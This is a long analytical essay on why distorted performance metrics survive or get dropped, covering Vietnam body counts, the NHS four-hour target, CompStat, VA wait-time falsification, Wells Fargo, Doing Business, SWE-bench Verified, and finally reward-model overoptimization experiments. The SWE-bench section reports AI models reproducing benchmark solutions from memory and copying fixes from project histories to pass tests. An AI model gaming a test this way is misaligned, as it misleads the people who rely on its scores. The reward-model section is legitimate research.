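Researchers could study Scotland's decision only because Scotland kept collecting the figures, which it did for three years. An organization that stops collecting the data when it drops a metric can no longer tell whether dropping it did any harm. England has partly avoided this problem. The regulation *Information relating to indicators no longer in the Quality and Outcomes Framework* requires practices to let NHS England extract data on a list of retired indicators, including those for lifestyle advice, cholesterol and thyroid tests. But according to NHS England's *INLIQ (indicators no longer in QOF) v48*, the collection covers only retired indicators on which further data would be useful. Someone therefore has to judge which removals are worth monitoring before their effects are known.

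Even a complete collection would leave open the question that Minchin and colleagues faced, which is whether a fall in the numbers after the payment stops reflects worse care or less recording. Doctors have less reason to record their work once they are no longer paid for it. Morales and colleagues recommend collecting data that depend less on how doctors keep records. For blood pressure, researchers could look at prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and hospital admissions for heart attacks among people with hypertension.

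An organization can also plan the removal to allow a fair comparison. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, a researcher from the 2018 study suggested ending payments at randomly chosen practices first. Evaluators could then compare care and record-keeping at those practices with care and record-keeping at practices still receiving payments over the same period, without the differences in history and policy that complicate a comparison between England and Scotland.

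## What became of body counts, the four-hour target and CompStat

Officials who could have ended the body count, the four-hour target and CompStat learned that people were gaming or falsifying the numbers. Even so, the NHS still uses the four-hour target, the New York police still use CompStat, and the US military went back to publishing body counts in Afghanistan almost four decades after it left Vietnam. Scotland, by contrast, set a date to stop paying family doctors for meeting indicators and kept collecting the data afterward, so researchers could see what followed.

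### Body counts under General Abrams

General Creighton Abrams, who took over from Westmoreland in Vietnam in 1968, changed the emphasis of the war instead of telling units to stop reporting kills or telling his subordinates to stop judging officers by them. He, the defense secretary or the president could have given those orders. On May 1, 1969, Abrams declared a new plan the authoritative guidance for American forces, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *MACV Strategic Objectives Plan Reemphasizes Pacification*. Military operations were now supposed to serve pacification, which meant bringing villages under the South Vietnamese government's control and keeping their people safe. The Commemoration links the change to weakened communist forces' greater reliance on insurgent attacks, a reason that would have applied even if every unit had counted kills honestly.

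Writers disagree about how much changed in practice. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, strategy changed after the communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968, and commanders began measuring progress by village security instead of body counts. HistoryNet supports Daddis's view that there was far more continuity between Abrams and his predecessor. The 1969 campaign plan, the first under Abrams, did not differ meaningfully from the 1968 plan.

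The career of Major General Julian Ewell supports Daddis's argument. Late in 1968 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to revive peace talks, and the Pentagon hurried to bring the Mekong Delta under South Vietnamese control before any deal. According to The American Conservative, the military gave Ewell, who was obsessed with the body count, a free hand there. His division then carried out Operation Speedy Express, in which it reported so many dead and so few captured weapons. Officials working on pacification were furious because they thought his heavy-handed methods had undone years of their work. Abrams, as Askonas points out, promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command, so an ambitious officer could learn more about what the Army rewarded from that promotion than from the new plan.

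The Army had a formal warning about the body count from the War College's study by June 1970, and Westmoreland, as chief of staff, could influence how the Army judged its officers. But the Army kept the study restricted until its combat units had left Vietnam, and the American body counts ended when American forces stopped fighting. Kinnard surveyed the generals in 1974, after the counts had ended.

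Earlier proof of false reporting might not have changed the strategy either. Askonas estimates that headquarters' totals were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. The largest share of reported kills came from artillery and bombing, and he thinks those kills were estimated more cautiously than the ones infantry patrols reported. He thinks American leaders were much more wrong about how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how far its forces could limit those losses by choosing when to fight, and an honest count would not have corrected either mistake.

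### The refusal to publish counts, and their return

According to *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*, a critical essay published in The New Republic in March 2011, American officers avoided the phrase "body count" for years after Vietnam. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan, General Tommy Franks told the public, "We don't do body counts." Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, recalled the daily counts from Vietnam and said body counts were not an appropriate metric for an insurgency.

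The military stopped announcing counts of enemy dead but still kept a tally in Iraq, which remained classified until a Freedom of Information Act request forced its release in 2007. Askonas argues that the body count in Vietnam would have remained useful if headquarters could have collected it in total secrecy, because the soldiers who did the counting were also judged by the result. Classifying the Iraq tally might therefore have made it more accurate, but not if commanders could still win promotion by reporting more kills.

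In Afghanistan, special operations forces and the 101st Airborne Division publicized their kill ratios, while other American forces did not. The command said it began counting bodies partly because of outside investigations into an airstrike in August 2008 that killed 33 Afghan civilians. In 2009 the coalition's senior spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, ordered the military not to publish body counts, saying that the number of insurgents killed had "little relevance to impacting the lives of Afghans".

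The order lasted about a year. General David Petraeus took command in 2010 and soon reported that his forces had killed or captured 235 insurgent leaders and 1,066 other fighters in three months. By February 2011 the coalition was announcing enemy deaths almost every day. The New Republic attributes the return of body counts to a change of strategy, from winning over the population to killing insurgents. A senior officer gave "time" as the reason for that change, because the White House wanted to narrow the war and start withdrawing.

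Rumsfeld and Smith both objected that the number was irrelevant, whether or not anyone had inflated it. False reporting probably mattered indirectly, since it had helped make the phrase "body count" an embarrassment. Because of that embarrassment, the military left counts out of most announcements for a while, but it kept counting, and a new commander published the counts again once they suited his strategy.

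### How the four-hour target survived

Only ministers could abolish the four-hour target. In 2004 the Labour government required that 98 percent of patients leave within four hours, and the cluster of departures just before the deadline was already visible in that year's records. The coalition government that took office in 2010 lowered the requirement to 95 percent but kept the deadline, so hospitals still had a reason to rush patients out just before it.

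The NHS last met the 95 percent standard over a full year in 2013–14. In June 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, announced a review of waiting-time targets, which Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, led. Matthews-King (2019), in *NHS waiting targets must not be binned to save managers’ blushes*, describes the proposals that followed in March 2019. Powis wanted to replace the four-hour target with three others:

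- a one-hour limit for treating the most urgent conditions, including mental health crises
- a measure of how long patients waited for an assessment after arriving
- the average wait across all patients

An average has no cutoff, so a hospital would improve its result even by shortening a nine-hour wait to six. Some people at NHS England also thought the old target was too blunt because, as the deadline approached, a patient with a sprained wrist was as likely to get a bed as one with a heart attack.

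The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents A&E doctors, wanted to keep the target alongside new measures and was "dismayed" by what it called myths about the target. Nigel Edwards, who ran the Nuffield Trust, thought the target was "overdue a check-up" but warned that less urgent patients could wait longer without it. Others suspected that officials wanted to drop the target because it brought bad headlines every month. IFS notes that in December 2019 only 79.8 percent of patients left A&E within four hours, the lowest share on record at the time. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, then hinted that he would scrap the target.

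Researchers at IFS and two American universities had estimated that the target saved lives. IFS warned that a faster limit for named conditions could miss patients whose illness was hard to diagnose on arrival. The four-hour limit covered those patients because it applied to everyone. Hospitals might also change recorded diagnoses to make a condition-based target easier to meet. But IFS acknowledged that concentrating on sepsis, strokes and heart attacks might save as many lives or more.

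Fourteen trusts tested the new measures from May 2019. During the trial they reported how many patients came to A&E but not how many stayed past four hours, according to NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions July 2026 Statistical Commentary* (2026). The published figures therefore do not show how four-hour waits changed at the hospitals no longer judged on them.

In January 2023 the government and NHS England published a recovery plan that kept the four-hour limit but lowered the goal again, to 76 percent of patients for March 2024. NHS England brought the 14 trusts back into the four-hour figures that June.

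### Four-hour and 12-hour waits in 2026

The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) found that performance against the four-hour target fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9 percent in 2025–26. The share of patients who spent 12 hours or more in A&E rose from about 3 percent before the pandemic to about 10 percent in 2025–26.

These two changes start from different years, so they don't show that hospitals shortened the waits near four hours by neglecting patients who had already passed the limit. Four-hour performance was also much worse in 2025–26 than before the pandemic, with an average for the year below the record low of December 2019. But the target gives hospitals a reason to neglect patients who have waited more than four hours, because any further wait doesn't affect measured performance.

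The recovery also overstates how much faster departments became. A growing share of visits went to minor injury units and urgent treatment centers, where about 96 percent of patients or more leave within four hours. That shift may be good for everyone, but it would have raised the national figure by about one of the four percentage points gained even if every type of department had performed exactly as it did in 2022–23. Major departments did improve, with the share of patients leaving within four hours rising from 56.7 to 60.9 percent.

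The return of the trial hospitals also complicates the comparison. NHS England warns that figures from the trial years cover a different group of trusts. Performance rose from 74.3 percent in March 2024 to 77.1 percent in March 2026, both after the trial. The gain was real but modest, and performance missed the interim goal in both months.

The National Audit Office points out that the interim goals up to 2026 applied only to March, although performance is usually worst in winter. A hospital could do badly in January and still meet the goal. The latest goal is an average of 85 percent over the whole of 2028–29, so the winter months now count. In *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026), the Institute for Government considers the government unlikely to meet any of its NHS goals.

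In 2025 the NHS added a target for 12-hour waits, allowing no more than 10 percent of patients to wait that long. It met the target in the first year, though the share of patients waiting 12 hours was still more than three times what it had been before the pandemic. The Office for National Statistics found that people who spend 12 hours or more in A&E are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spend two hours there. Some of that difference must arise because sicker patients stay longer, but the new target at least covers long waits beyond the four-hour limit, which the four-hour target does not measure. It also creates another deadline around which departures may cluster.

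NHS England still leads with the four-hour figure. In *Busiest summer ever for NHS* (2026), it celebrated a record 5,462,182 patients seen within four hours between June and August. Total visits also reached a record, 7,268,445, so about a quarter of them, or 1.8 million, took longer than four hours.

Missing a target does not mean the metric has failed. When almost every hospital reported 95 percent, the figure hid a good deal of rushing and some needless admissions. The later fall in performance reflected a real deterioration. The National Audit Office found that hospitals were fuller, admitted patients stayed longer, and more than 2,200 people were waiting in A&E corridors on a typical day in May 2026. If ministers had abolished the target in 2019 because the NHS kept missing it, they would have lost one of the clearest signs of that decline.

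### Why CompStat survived

New York's police unions warned publicly in March 2004 that officers were downgrading crimes. The police commissioner runs CompStat and the mayor appoints the commissioner, so either could have ended the meetings or stopped judging commanders by the crime figures. Ray Kelly, the commissioner at the time, did neither. Almost seven years after the warning, he appointed a committee to review how the department checked its figures, on the assumption that the department would keep using them.

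The committee's findings gave him little reason to stop. Its estimates of missing crimes were small compared with the long fall in crime. The problem also had an obvious remedy that body counts lacked, since auditors can reread a crime report and correct its category, but nobody could go back to a battlefield in the Mekong Delta to recount the dead.

Mayors also need the figures. Lane calls crime numbers a key measure of a mayor's performance, and Eric Adams won the 2021 election partly by promising to bring back safety. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, presented the quarterly figures with Commissioner Jessica Tisch at police headquarters in July 2026. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Joins NYPD Commissioner Jessica S. Tisch* (2026), he credited the city's approach to public safety with the safest start to a year on record. A mayor who dropped the figures would lose the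 best evidence of success and probably look as if he had something to hide.

The department now has teams whose only job is to check whether officers classified crimes properly, and it publishes the corrected totals. The City of New York reports that its inspector general for the police regularly attended CompStat meetings in 2025. That December, the City Council passed a reform of how the department reports its clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that it resolves, for example by an arrest. The Council's *Council evaluation demonstrates current data policies impede transparency* (2025) found that the department had somewhat improved these data but that significant limitations remained.

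The clearance rate gives the public a measure of what the police do about crime, but it is a poor check on the crime count, because a precinct that leaves unsolved thefts out of its records lowers its crime figure and raises its clearance rate. The inspector general's presence may discourage abuse at the meetings, but an observer there can't see whether an officer turned a victim away the week before.

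The audits also come too late for many uses of the figures. *Reality Check* (Hall, 2026) tracks the count for February 2025. The department first reported 135 subway crimes that month and credited its safety plan with a fall of 15.1 percent. A year later, revisions had raised that month's total to 162 and turned the fall into a slight rise. Hall, a retired deputy inspector who carried out Vital City's analysis of the revisions, advises readers to treat the monthly figures as a first draft. Commanders at weekly CompStat meetings have to answer for even more recent numbers.

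This delay matters more for subway crime than it used to. Lane reports that later corrections raised the totals by an average of 2.2 percent between 2018 and 2022, then by 4.6 percent in 2023, 8.7 percent in 2024 and 11.2 percent in 2025. Liz Glazer, Vital City's founder, objects to officials taking a "victory lap" before the corrections arrive. A spokesman for Mamdani answered that every administration publishes crime figures knowing they may change. Waiting for the audit would avoid the problem, but the public would then learn about a rise in crime months late.

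Shortly before the City Council's hearing in September 2026, the NYPD announced a 6.6 percent fall in major crime for August, while felony assaults rose 3.1 percent, as ABC7 New York reported. The department kept publicizing its crime figures after the hearing, announcing on December 3 that major crime was down 6.2 percent for the year so far.

That announcement led with shootings and murders, however. The city had 584 shooting incidents in the first 11 months of 2026, down from 653 in the same months of 2025, the previous record low. Shooting incidents are a more reliable measure than most. When the department corrected its figures for the second quarter of 2025, the counts for all seven major crimes rose and only the number of shooting incidents stayed the same. The department may have chosen these figures simply because they were records, but they also leave less room for dispute over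 how to classify a crime. They don't cover theft, where much of the known misclassification happened.

An outside auditor would be a larger change. John Eterno told Lane that the department has resisted the idea, and officials declined to discuss it. The department has accepted more checking as long as its own staff do most of it.

### Why proof of failure rarely ended the metric

In these cases, proof that a metric was distorted led more readily to repairs than to abandonment. In New York, the survey and recordings prompted a review of the audits. Evidence of distortion gave the NHS review a reason to look for better measures, but ministers kept the four-hour target. The body count disappeared when American forces left Vietnam and returned when a commander again wanted to show that he was killing the enemy. Its use depended more on who was in charge and what they wanted to achieve than on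 any study of false reporting.

The evidence sometimes supported keeping a metric. The four-hour target had apparently saved thousands of lives, so the doctors who defended it had a strong case, and New York's crime figures were still good evidence of the city's long fall in crime. The body count was the hardest to defend, because even an accurate total was little help in judging who was winning. It was also the hardest to check and the easiest for the Army to keep quiet about.

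Anyone who wants to end a metric also has to say what will replace it. An army without a front line still has to report progress to its government, and a mayor still has to say whether the city is safer. Powis proposed measures to replace the four-hour A&E target, but they would have brought their own opportunities for gaming. Ministers could also see the old target's faults far more clearly than those of the new measures, which 14 trusts had only begun to try.

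These three metrics are well documented partly because they lasted so long and caused so much argument. A metric that a manager quietly dropped after one bad audit would leave historians much less to study. The famous cases therefore probably make proof that a metric has failed look less effective than it is.

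## Metrics that were dropped outright, and what prompted it

Some organizations have dropped a metric or a target outright, whereas body counts, the four-hour target and CompStat all survived or returned after proof of distortion. The US veterans' hospitals dropped a 14-day goal for appointments in 2014, the bank Wells Fargo dropped its sales goals in 2016, and the World Bank dropped its ranking of business regulation in 2021. The bodies that judge American hospitals loosened and later retired a rule on how quickly pneumonia patients should get antibiotics. In 2026 the AI developer OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular test of coding ability. Some of these numbers lasted little more than a year after the first known warning, but one set of waiting-time figures drew warnings for nine years.

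### The veterans' hospitals' 14-day goal

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest health systems in the United States. In fiscal year 2011, its goal was to see patients within 14 days, and managers' performance contracts included that goal. The VA reported meeting it for 94 percent of primary care appointments and 95 percent of specialist appointments.

The VA measured a patient's wait from the "desired date", the day on which the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. Suppose a veteran called on June 1 asking to come in as soon as possible, and the first opening was on August 1. The true wait was 61 days, but a scheduler could find the opening, ask whether August 1 was acceptable, leave the program and start again with August 1 as the desired date. The computer then showed a wait of zero. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient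 Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes this method and several others, including booking a new appointment on top of an old one to erase the earlier date.

The warnings began before the 14-day goal existed. The VA Office of Inspector General (2007) told Congress that in 2005, when the goal was 30 days, it had examined a sample of 1,104 appointments and found problems with the reliability of the reported waits. Health officials disputed a second audit in 2007 and rejected all nine recommendations of a third in 2008. In April 2010 a senior official sent hospitals a memo listing the tricks that some of them used to improve their scores, so the department knew how staff falsified waits before it began holding them to the 14-day goal.

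The tighter goal soon drew warnings too. The VA had reported that 95 percent of first-time mental health patients received a full evaluation within 14 days. In April 2012, the inspector general used the same information and calculated 49 percent. That December, GAO's *VA Health Care* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, called the waiting times unreliable. Three schedulers at hospitals the auditors visited had changed desired dates to fit the available openings.

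The department accepted the auditors' recommendations, but in May 2013 it waived that year's requirement that hospital directors certify they followed the scheduling rules. Directors had resisted signing because they feared the inspector general might later prove them wrong.

At the Phoenix hospital, part of primary care doctors' performance pay depended on a related measure, the number of days until a doctor's third open appointment. The average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013. Some of the fall came from moving distant appointments forward. Schedulers also admitted holding back new patients' requests, and by August about 1,200 veterans were on an electronic list waiting to be given an appointment. When the director's office announced "extraordinary" progress that July, a program analyst replied that the long waits before booking were "unethical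 and a disservice to our Veterans". An internal ethics review recommended publishing the length of the list alongside the successes, but the hospital did not do so at the time.

The director claimed that 50 percent of new patients got a primary care appointment within 14 days. The inspector general checked 107 appointments from August 2013, the month the claim was based on, and in a final report a year later estimated the share at about 16 percent. The sample was small, but the upper limit of the 90 percent confidence interval was only 24 percent. The sample also covered only completed appointments, and investigators eventually found more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting but weren't on the official list.

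In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix. Congress took up the matter in April, and the inspector general published interim findings on May 28. Two days later the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) released its own national audit, which recommended removing the wait-time goal from executives' contracts. Eric Shinseki, the secretary who had set the goal, resigned the same day, according to *VA Audit* (2014). On June 9 the acting secretary, Sloan Gibson, announced that the VA would drop the goal. Gibson later told senators that the VA had amended over 13,000 employees' performance plans by July 3 (*Statement of the Honorable Sloan D. Gibson*, 2014).

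The alleged deaths brought the case to public attention, but they were harder to prove than the false wait times. The inspector general found 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not say conclusively that poor or late care had caused any deaths.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) dropped its target for waits but kept the metric. It promised to publish waits twice a month and to start surveying patients, including veterans seeking care for the first time, about their satisfaction. With the reward gone, schedulers had less reason to enter false dates. But the government's auditors still considered the data unreliable after the VA launched a website in 2017 for comparing waits, according to Health Data Management's *GAO calls into question reliability of VA wait-time data*. The department had also replaced its scheduling policy in 2014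 with a series of memos that staff told the auditors were confusing, so schedulers still lacked clear instructions for entering the right date.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo gave branch employees goals for how many products, such as accounts and credit cards, they sold. Some employees met the goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016, federal regulators and a city official announced penalties of $185 million. The bank ended the sales goals later that year, and in 2017 it introduced a pay plan that gave more weight to customer service.

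The bank's managers had known about improper sales for years. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the bank had fired 5,300 employees over five years in connection with sales practices, or more than 1,000 a year, so it must have been dealing with the problem by about 2011. When so many people break the same rule every year, the goals themselves are a likely cause, and replacing the employees will not remove it. But a manager could take the firings as proof that the bank was catching dishonest employees.

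Wells Fargo's directors said they first learned of the 5,300 firings when the authorities announced the penalties. Their own investigation blamed Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank until two months before the announcement. It concluded that she had kept the number of firings from the board and "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*.

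Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. But the board was investigating a failure under its own supervision. A background paper by the California State Assembly notes that the four directors in charge of the investigation included the chair of the board's risk committee. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the investigation failed to get at the root causes. The firings are good evidence that managers knew of the problem. The directors' claim that they themselves did not know deserves more caution, because it also protected them from blame.

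### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared about their rankings. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes how insiders at the Bank, under pressure from governments, pushed the researchers to change their findings.

Campaigners and academics had long objected to the method behind the World Bank's ranking, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) points to criticism the group had published as early as 2013. The ranking continued despite these objections. In June 2020, people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to the World Bank (2021), management paused the next edition and ordered a series of reviews and audits.

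On September 16, 2021, the World Bank's board released an investigation by an outside law firm, and management ended the Doing Business ranking the same day. The investigators had examined alleged pressure from Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, and Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, to change data in China's favor. Georgieva rejected the findings about her. Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report* quotes another finding, that an official had overruled the ranking's staff and told them not to recognize three reforms in Azerbaijan, which held down that country's score.

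The Bank published corrections to the data but still ended the ranking, saying that "trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital". Governments and investors could not easily repeat the researchers' work, so the ranking was useful only if they believed the Bank had compiled it honestly.

An outside panel's review of the method appeared on September 20, four days after the Bank decided to drop Doing Business. Managers may have known the panel's conclusions earlier, and on September 8 they had received a draft report from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, later published as *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. But the Bank did not wait for a public debate about the method. It had no replacement ready and promised only a "new approach". The first edition of the successor, Business Ready, came out in 2024.

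### The four-hour antibiotic rule

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, judged hospitals partly by the share of their pneumonia patients who received their first antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Hospitals' results were public, and payment increasingly depended on such measures.

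The rule seems sensible for patients who clearly have pneumonia, but many arrive with a cough or breathlessness that could have several causes, and doctors may need more than four hours to find the right one. A hospital learned which patients counted toward the measure only after doctors had diagnosed them. It could therefore protect its score most safely, without misreporting anything, by giving antibiotics early to anyone who might have pneumonia.

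In 2006, Mark Metersky and colleagues published an article in the journal *Chest* that, according to HCPLive, examined whether the four-hour measure was appropriate and warned that hospitals were under increasing pressure to maximize their scores. The next year Jesse Pines, an emergency physician, wrote that regulators should not expect doctors to identify every case within four hours, because some patients have unusual symptoms or cannot describe them.

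Studies then found evidence of harm. American Medical News (2008) reported one in which doctors were 39 percent more likely to diagnose pneumonia wrongly because of the pressure to meet the rule. An earlier study had similar results. A third linked heavy antibiotic use under the rule to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can encourage. One outbreak could have had other causes, and a relative increase of 39 percent doesn't show how many patients received the wrong treatment. But the studies supported what doctors had predicted from how the rule worked.

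By July 2008 the time limit for giving antibiotics to patients with pneumonia had risen to six hours. Wachter and colleagues' *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) attributes the change to criticism that the rule pressured doctors to give antibiotics before they were sure of the diagnosis. Pines (2009), in a review for an association of emergency physicians, still judged the evidence for measuring antibiotic timing inconsistent. Regulators later retired the measure. The clinical studies explain the longer limit better than the retirement, because the six-hour limit had already eased some of the pressure they described.

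Wachter and colleagues drew five lessons. The first, which explains the original mistake, is that results from patients with a known diagnosis may not apply to undiagnosed patients. Researchers can look back at people who had pneumonia and check whether early antibiotics helped them, but an emergency doctor doesn't yet know which patients have pneumonia.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. Each of its 500 problems is based on a real bug report or request from an open-source software project. The AI system changes the project's code, and automated tests it cannot see check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after 93 software developers helped screen problems from an earlier version. AI companies then routinely quoted their scores when they launched new models.

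The first warning came on launch day, when OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that models trained on internet text had probably seen the benchmark's problems, which came from public websites. This exposure, called contamination, can raise a score without any improvement in programming ability.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these problems had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests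 covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, were therefore faulty. A model that solved everything except those would score about 84 percent, so a score of 80.9 percent left little room to measure real progress. A model could still pass a faulty test if it remembered the original programmers' solution. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, including its own, and got each model to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

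On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, a critic who had checked all of SWE-bench Pro warned in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that between 15 and 24 percent of its problems could not be solved. OpenAI finished its own audit in July, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and retracted its recommendation. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

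Other organizations continued to use the benchmark after OpenAI stopped. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) found that AI companies kept reporting scores on one or both benchmarks, with footnotes about memorization. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still lists it.

### Comparing the triggers

The table counts from the first warning in the documents described above. Earlier ones may exist, especially at Wells Fargo.

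| Metric or target | First known warning | Immediate trigger | End | Years | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' 14-day goal | 2005, about waits under a 30-day goal; 2012, about the 14-day figures | Phoenix scandal and national audit | June 2014 | 9, or 2 from the later warning | Patient satisfaction survey; waits still published |
| Wells Fargo sales goals | By about 2011 | Public penalties | 2016 | 5 or more | Pay plan with more weight on service |
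| Doing Business ranking | June 2020, about altered data; by 2013, about the method | Outside investigation | September 2021 | 1¼, or 8 from the earlier warning | None ready |
| Four-hour antibiotic rule | 2006 | Clinical studies and criticism | Six-hour limit by July 2008; retired later | About 2, to the longer limit | Six-hour limit, then none |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI's audit | February 2026 | 1½ | SWE-bench Pro, for five months |

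Evidence alone cannot explain when the veterans' goal ended. The department had known since at least 2010 how staff falsified wait times. In April 2012 the inspector general found a gap of 46 percentage points between the reported and recalculated mental health figures, yet the department kept the goal for two more years. The interim Phoenix findings and the national audit added evidence in the spring of 2014. Wells Fargo likewise had records of thousands of firings before it changed its goals.

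A public scandal fits the timing better in both cases, and may also explain why both organizations responded by dropping a metric. The VA needed more doctors and appointments, which would take years to provide, but the acting secretary could remove a target from performance plans in weeks. Doing Business is less straightforward, because the law firm's findings became public on the day the ranking ended, so outrage at them could not have forced the decision. But the Bank's managers knew what was about to come out and may have acted to limit the damage.

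Scandal matters partly because it can hurt the people in charge. Until 2014, VA hospital directors risked a poor appraisal if they reported honest wait times and usually suffered nothing if they reported false ones. After the Phoenix allegations, defending the wait-time goal became the riskier choice. At Wells Fargo, the largest financial penalties for executives came too late to explain the decision to drop the sales goals. The goals had already ended by April 2017, when Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the board was taking back another $28 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47 million from Tolstedt.

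New leaders may find it easier to drop a predecessor's target. Shinseki had set the 14-day goal, and his successor announced its removal ten days after he resigned. But Shinseki had ordered the national audit that recommended this, so he might have done the same if he had stayed. At Wells Fargo, the sales goals remained after Tolstedt left the retail bank and ended only after the penalties two months later. Kim and Georgieva had both left the World Bank before staff reported the altered data in 2020. That may have made it safer for staff to come forward and easier for the remaining managers to act on the reports.

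The four-hour A&E target was difficult to replace, but the World Bank dropped its metric without a substitute. It could do so because nobody required it to rank countries, and governments could consult other international indicators in the meantime. The two metrics that were dropped without a scandal had substitutes ready. Having one ready made OpenAI's old benchmark easier to give up, but the substitute itself failed within five months.

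No single explanation fits all five cases, but it is probably most useful to ask what the people who could end a metric would lose by admitting it had failed. VA leaders would have had to withdraw years of reported success, and they resisted the auditors until a scandal made resistance more damaging. By 2020 the most senior of the accused World Bank officials had left and could no longer resist. OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified to promote its models, but scores had almost stopped rising, so the benchmark was no longer much use as advertising.

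### Why the antibiotic rule needed no scandal

The Joint Commission and Medicare wrote the antibiotic rule but were not judged by it. A poor score made a hospital look bad, but changing the limit did not make either body look worse. They also claimed to base their measures on clinical evidence, so they could hardly dismiss objections from published studies. Wells Fargo's managers made no such claim about their sales goals, and journals were not going to publish studies refuting them.

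The critics were also well placed to object. Emergency doctors saw the rule's effects themselves and could publish under their own names without confessing to fraud, because following the rule too eagerly was not misconduct. A VA scheduler who described how to produce a wait of zero would have been admitting to falsification. The doctors also had the backing of a professional association, while the Phoenix analyst who complained had no recourse beyond an e-mail to superiors.

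The clinical research on the antibiotic-timing rule concerned its effect on patients, so better record-keeping would not have resolved the problem. Recording antibiotic times more accurately would not have helped a patient with the wrong diagnosis. When an auditor finds false waiting times, however, an organization can promise to train its schedulers and keep the target, as the VA repeatedly did. Clinical research also examined the four-hour A&E target, but the findings supported it.

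Changing the antibiotic rule was also easy. Regulators could add two hours to the time limit and leave everything else in place, and they still had other measures of hospital care, including those for heart attacks and heart failure. The VA's leaders, by contrast, had based their public claims about access to care on the 14-day figures.

### The trouble with choosing cases by their ending

These five cases were chosen because organizations dropped the metric. They can show what happened beforehand, but not how often the same events happen and the metric stays in use. If scandals exposed 100 distorted metrics and organizations dropped only three, someone who studied just those three would find a scandal every time and might conclude that scandals get metrics dropped, although the other 97 stayed in use.

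The history of each case partly solves this problem, because some triggers failed before another succeeded. Between July 2005 and the interim Phoenix findings, the VA's inspector general published 19 reports on waiting times and access to care. Not all of them called for a change in the targets, but together they are reasonable evidence that audits alone had little effect on that department, and much weaker evidence about other organizations. New York's police kept CompStat after a scandal of their own, so scandals do not always lead organizations to drop a metric either.

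The VA also faced several triggers within two weeks in 2014: the interim findings, its own audit and the loss of its secretary. No comparison within the case can separate their effects. The number of years between the first criticism of a metric and its end is also uncertain, because almost any metric has had an early critic, and someone who already knows that the metric failed will search the records harder for one.

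A fairer test would start with the warnings, so that it included the metrics that organizations quietly kept. Researchers could list every inspector general's report from a given year that found a distorted performance figure, then follow all of those figures for ten years, including the obscure ones. They could record which figures were followed by a scandal, a new leader or a ready substitute, and compare how often organizations dropped the figures in each group.

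## Experiments on how reward models fail under training

In every case so far, someone had to estimate how far a metric had moved away from the goal. Researchers studying reward models can create an artificial goal that they can measure exactly. They can then train a language model against an imperfect copy of that goal and track both scores during training.

### The gold model experiment

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The three OpenAI researchers needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

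The researchers scored pairs of answers with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models could only approximate the gold model's scores, just as a real reward model only approximates what people prefer.

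They then raised the smaller model's score in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which means keeping the highest-scoring of n answers. The gold model also scored the results but had no influence on either process, so its scores served as an independent measure.

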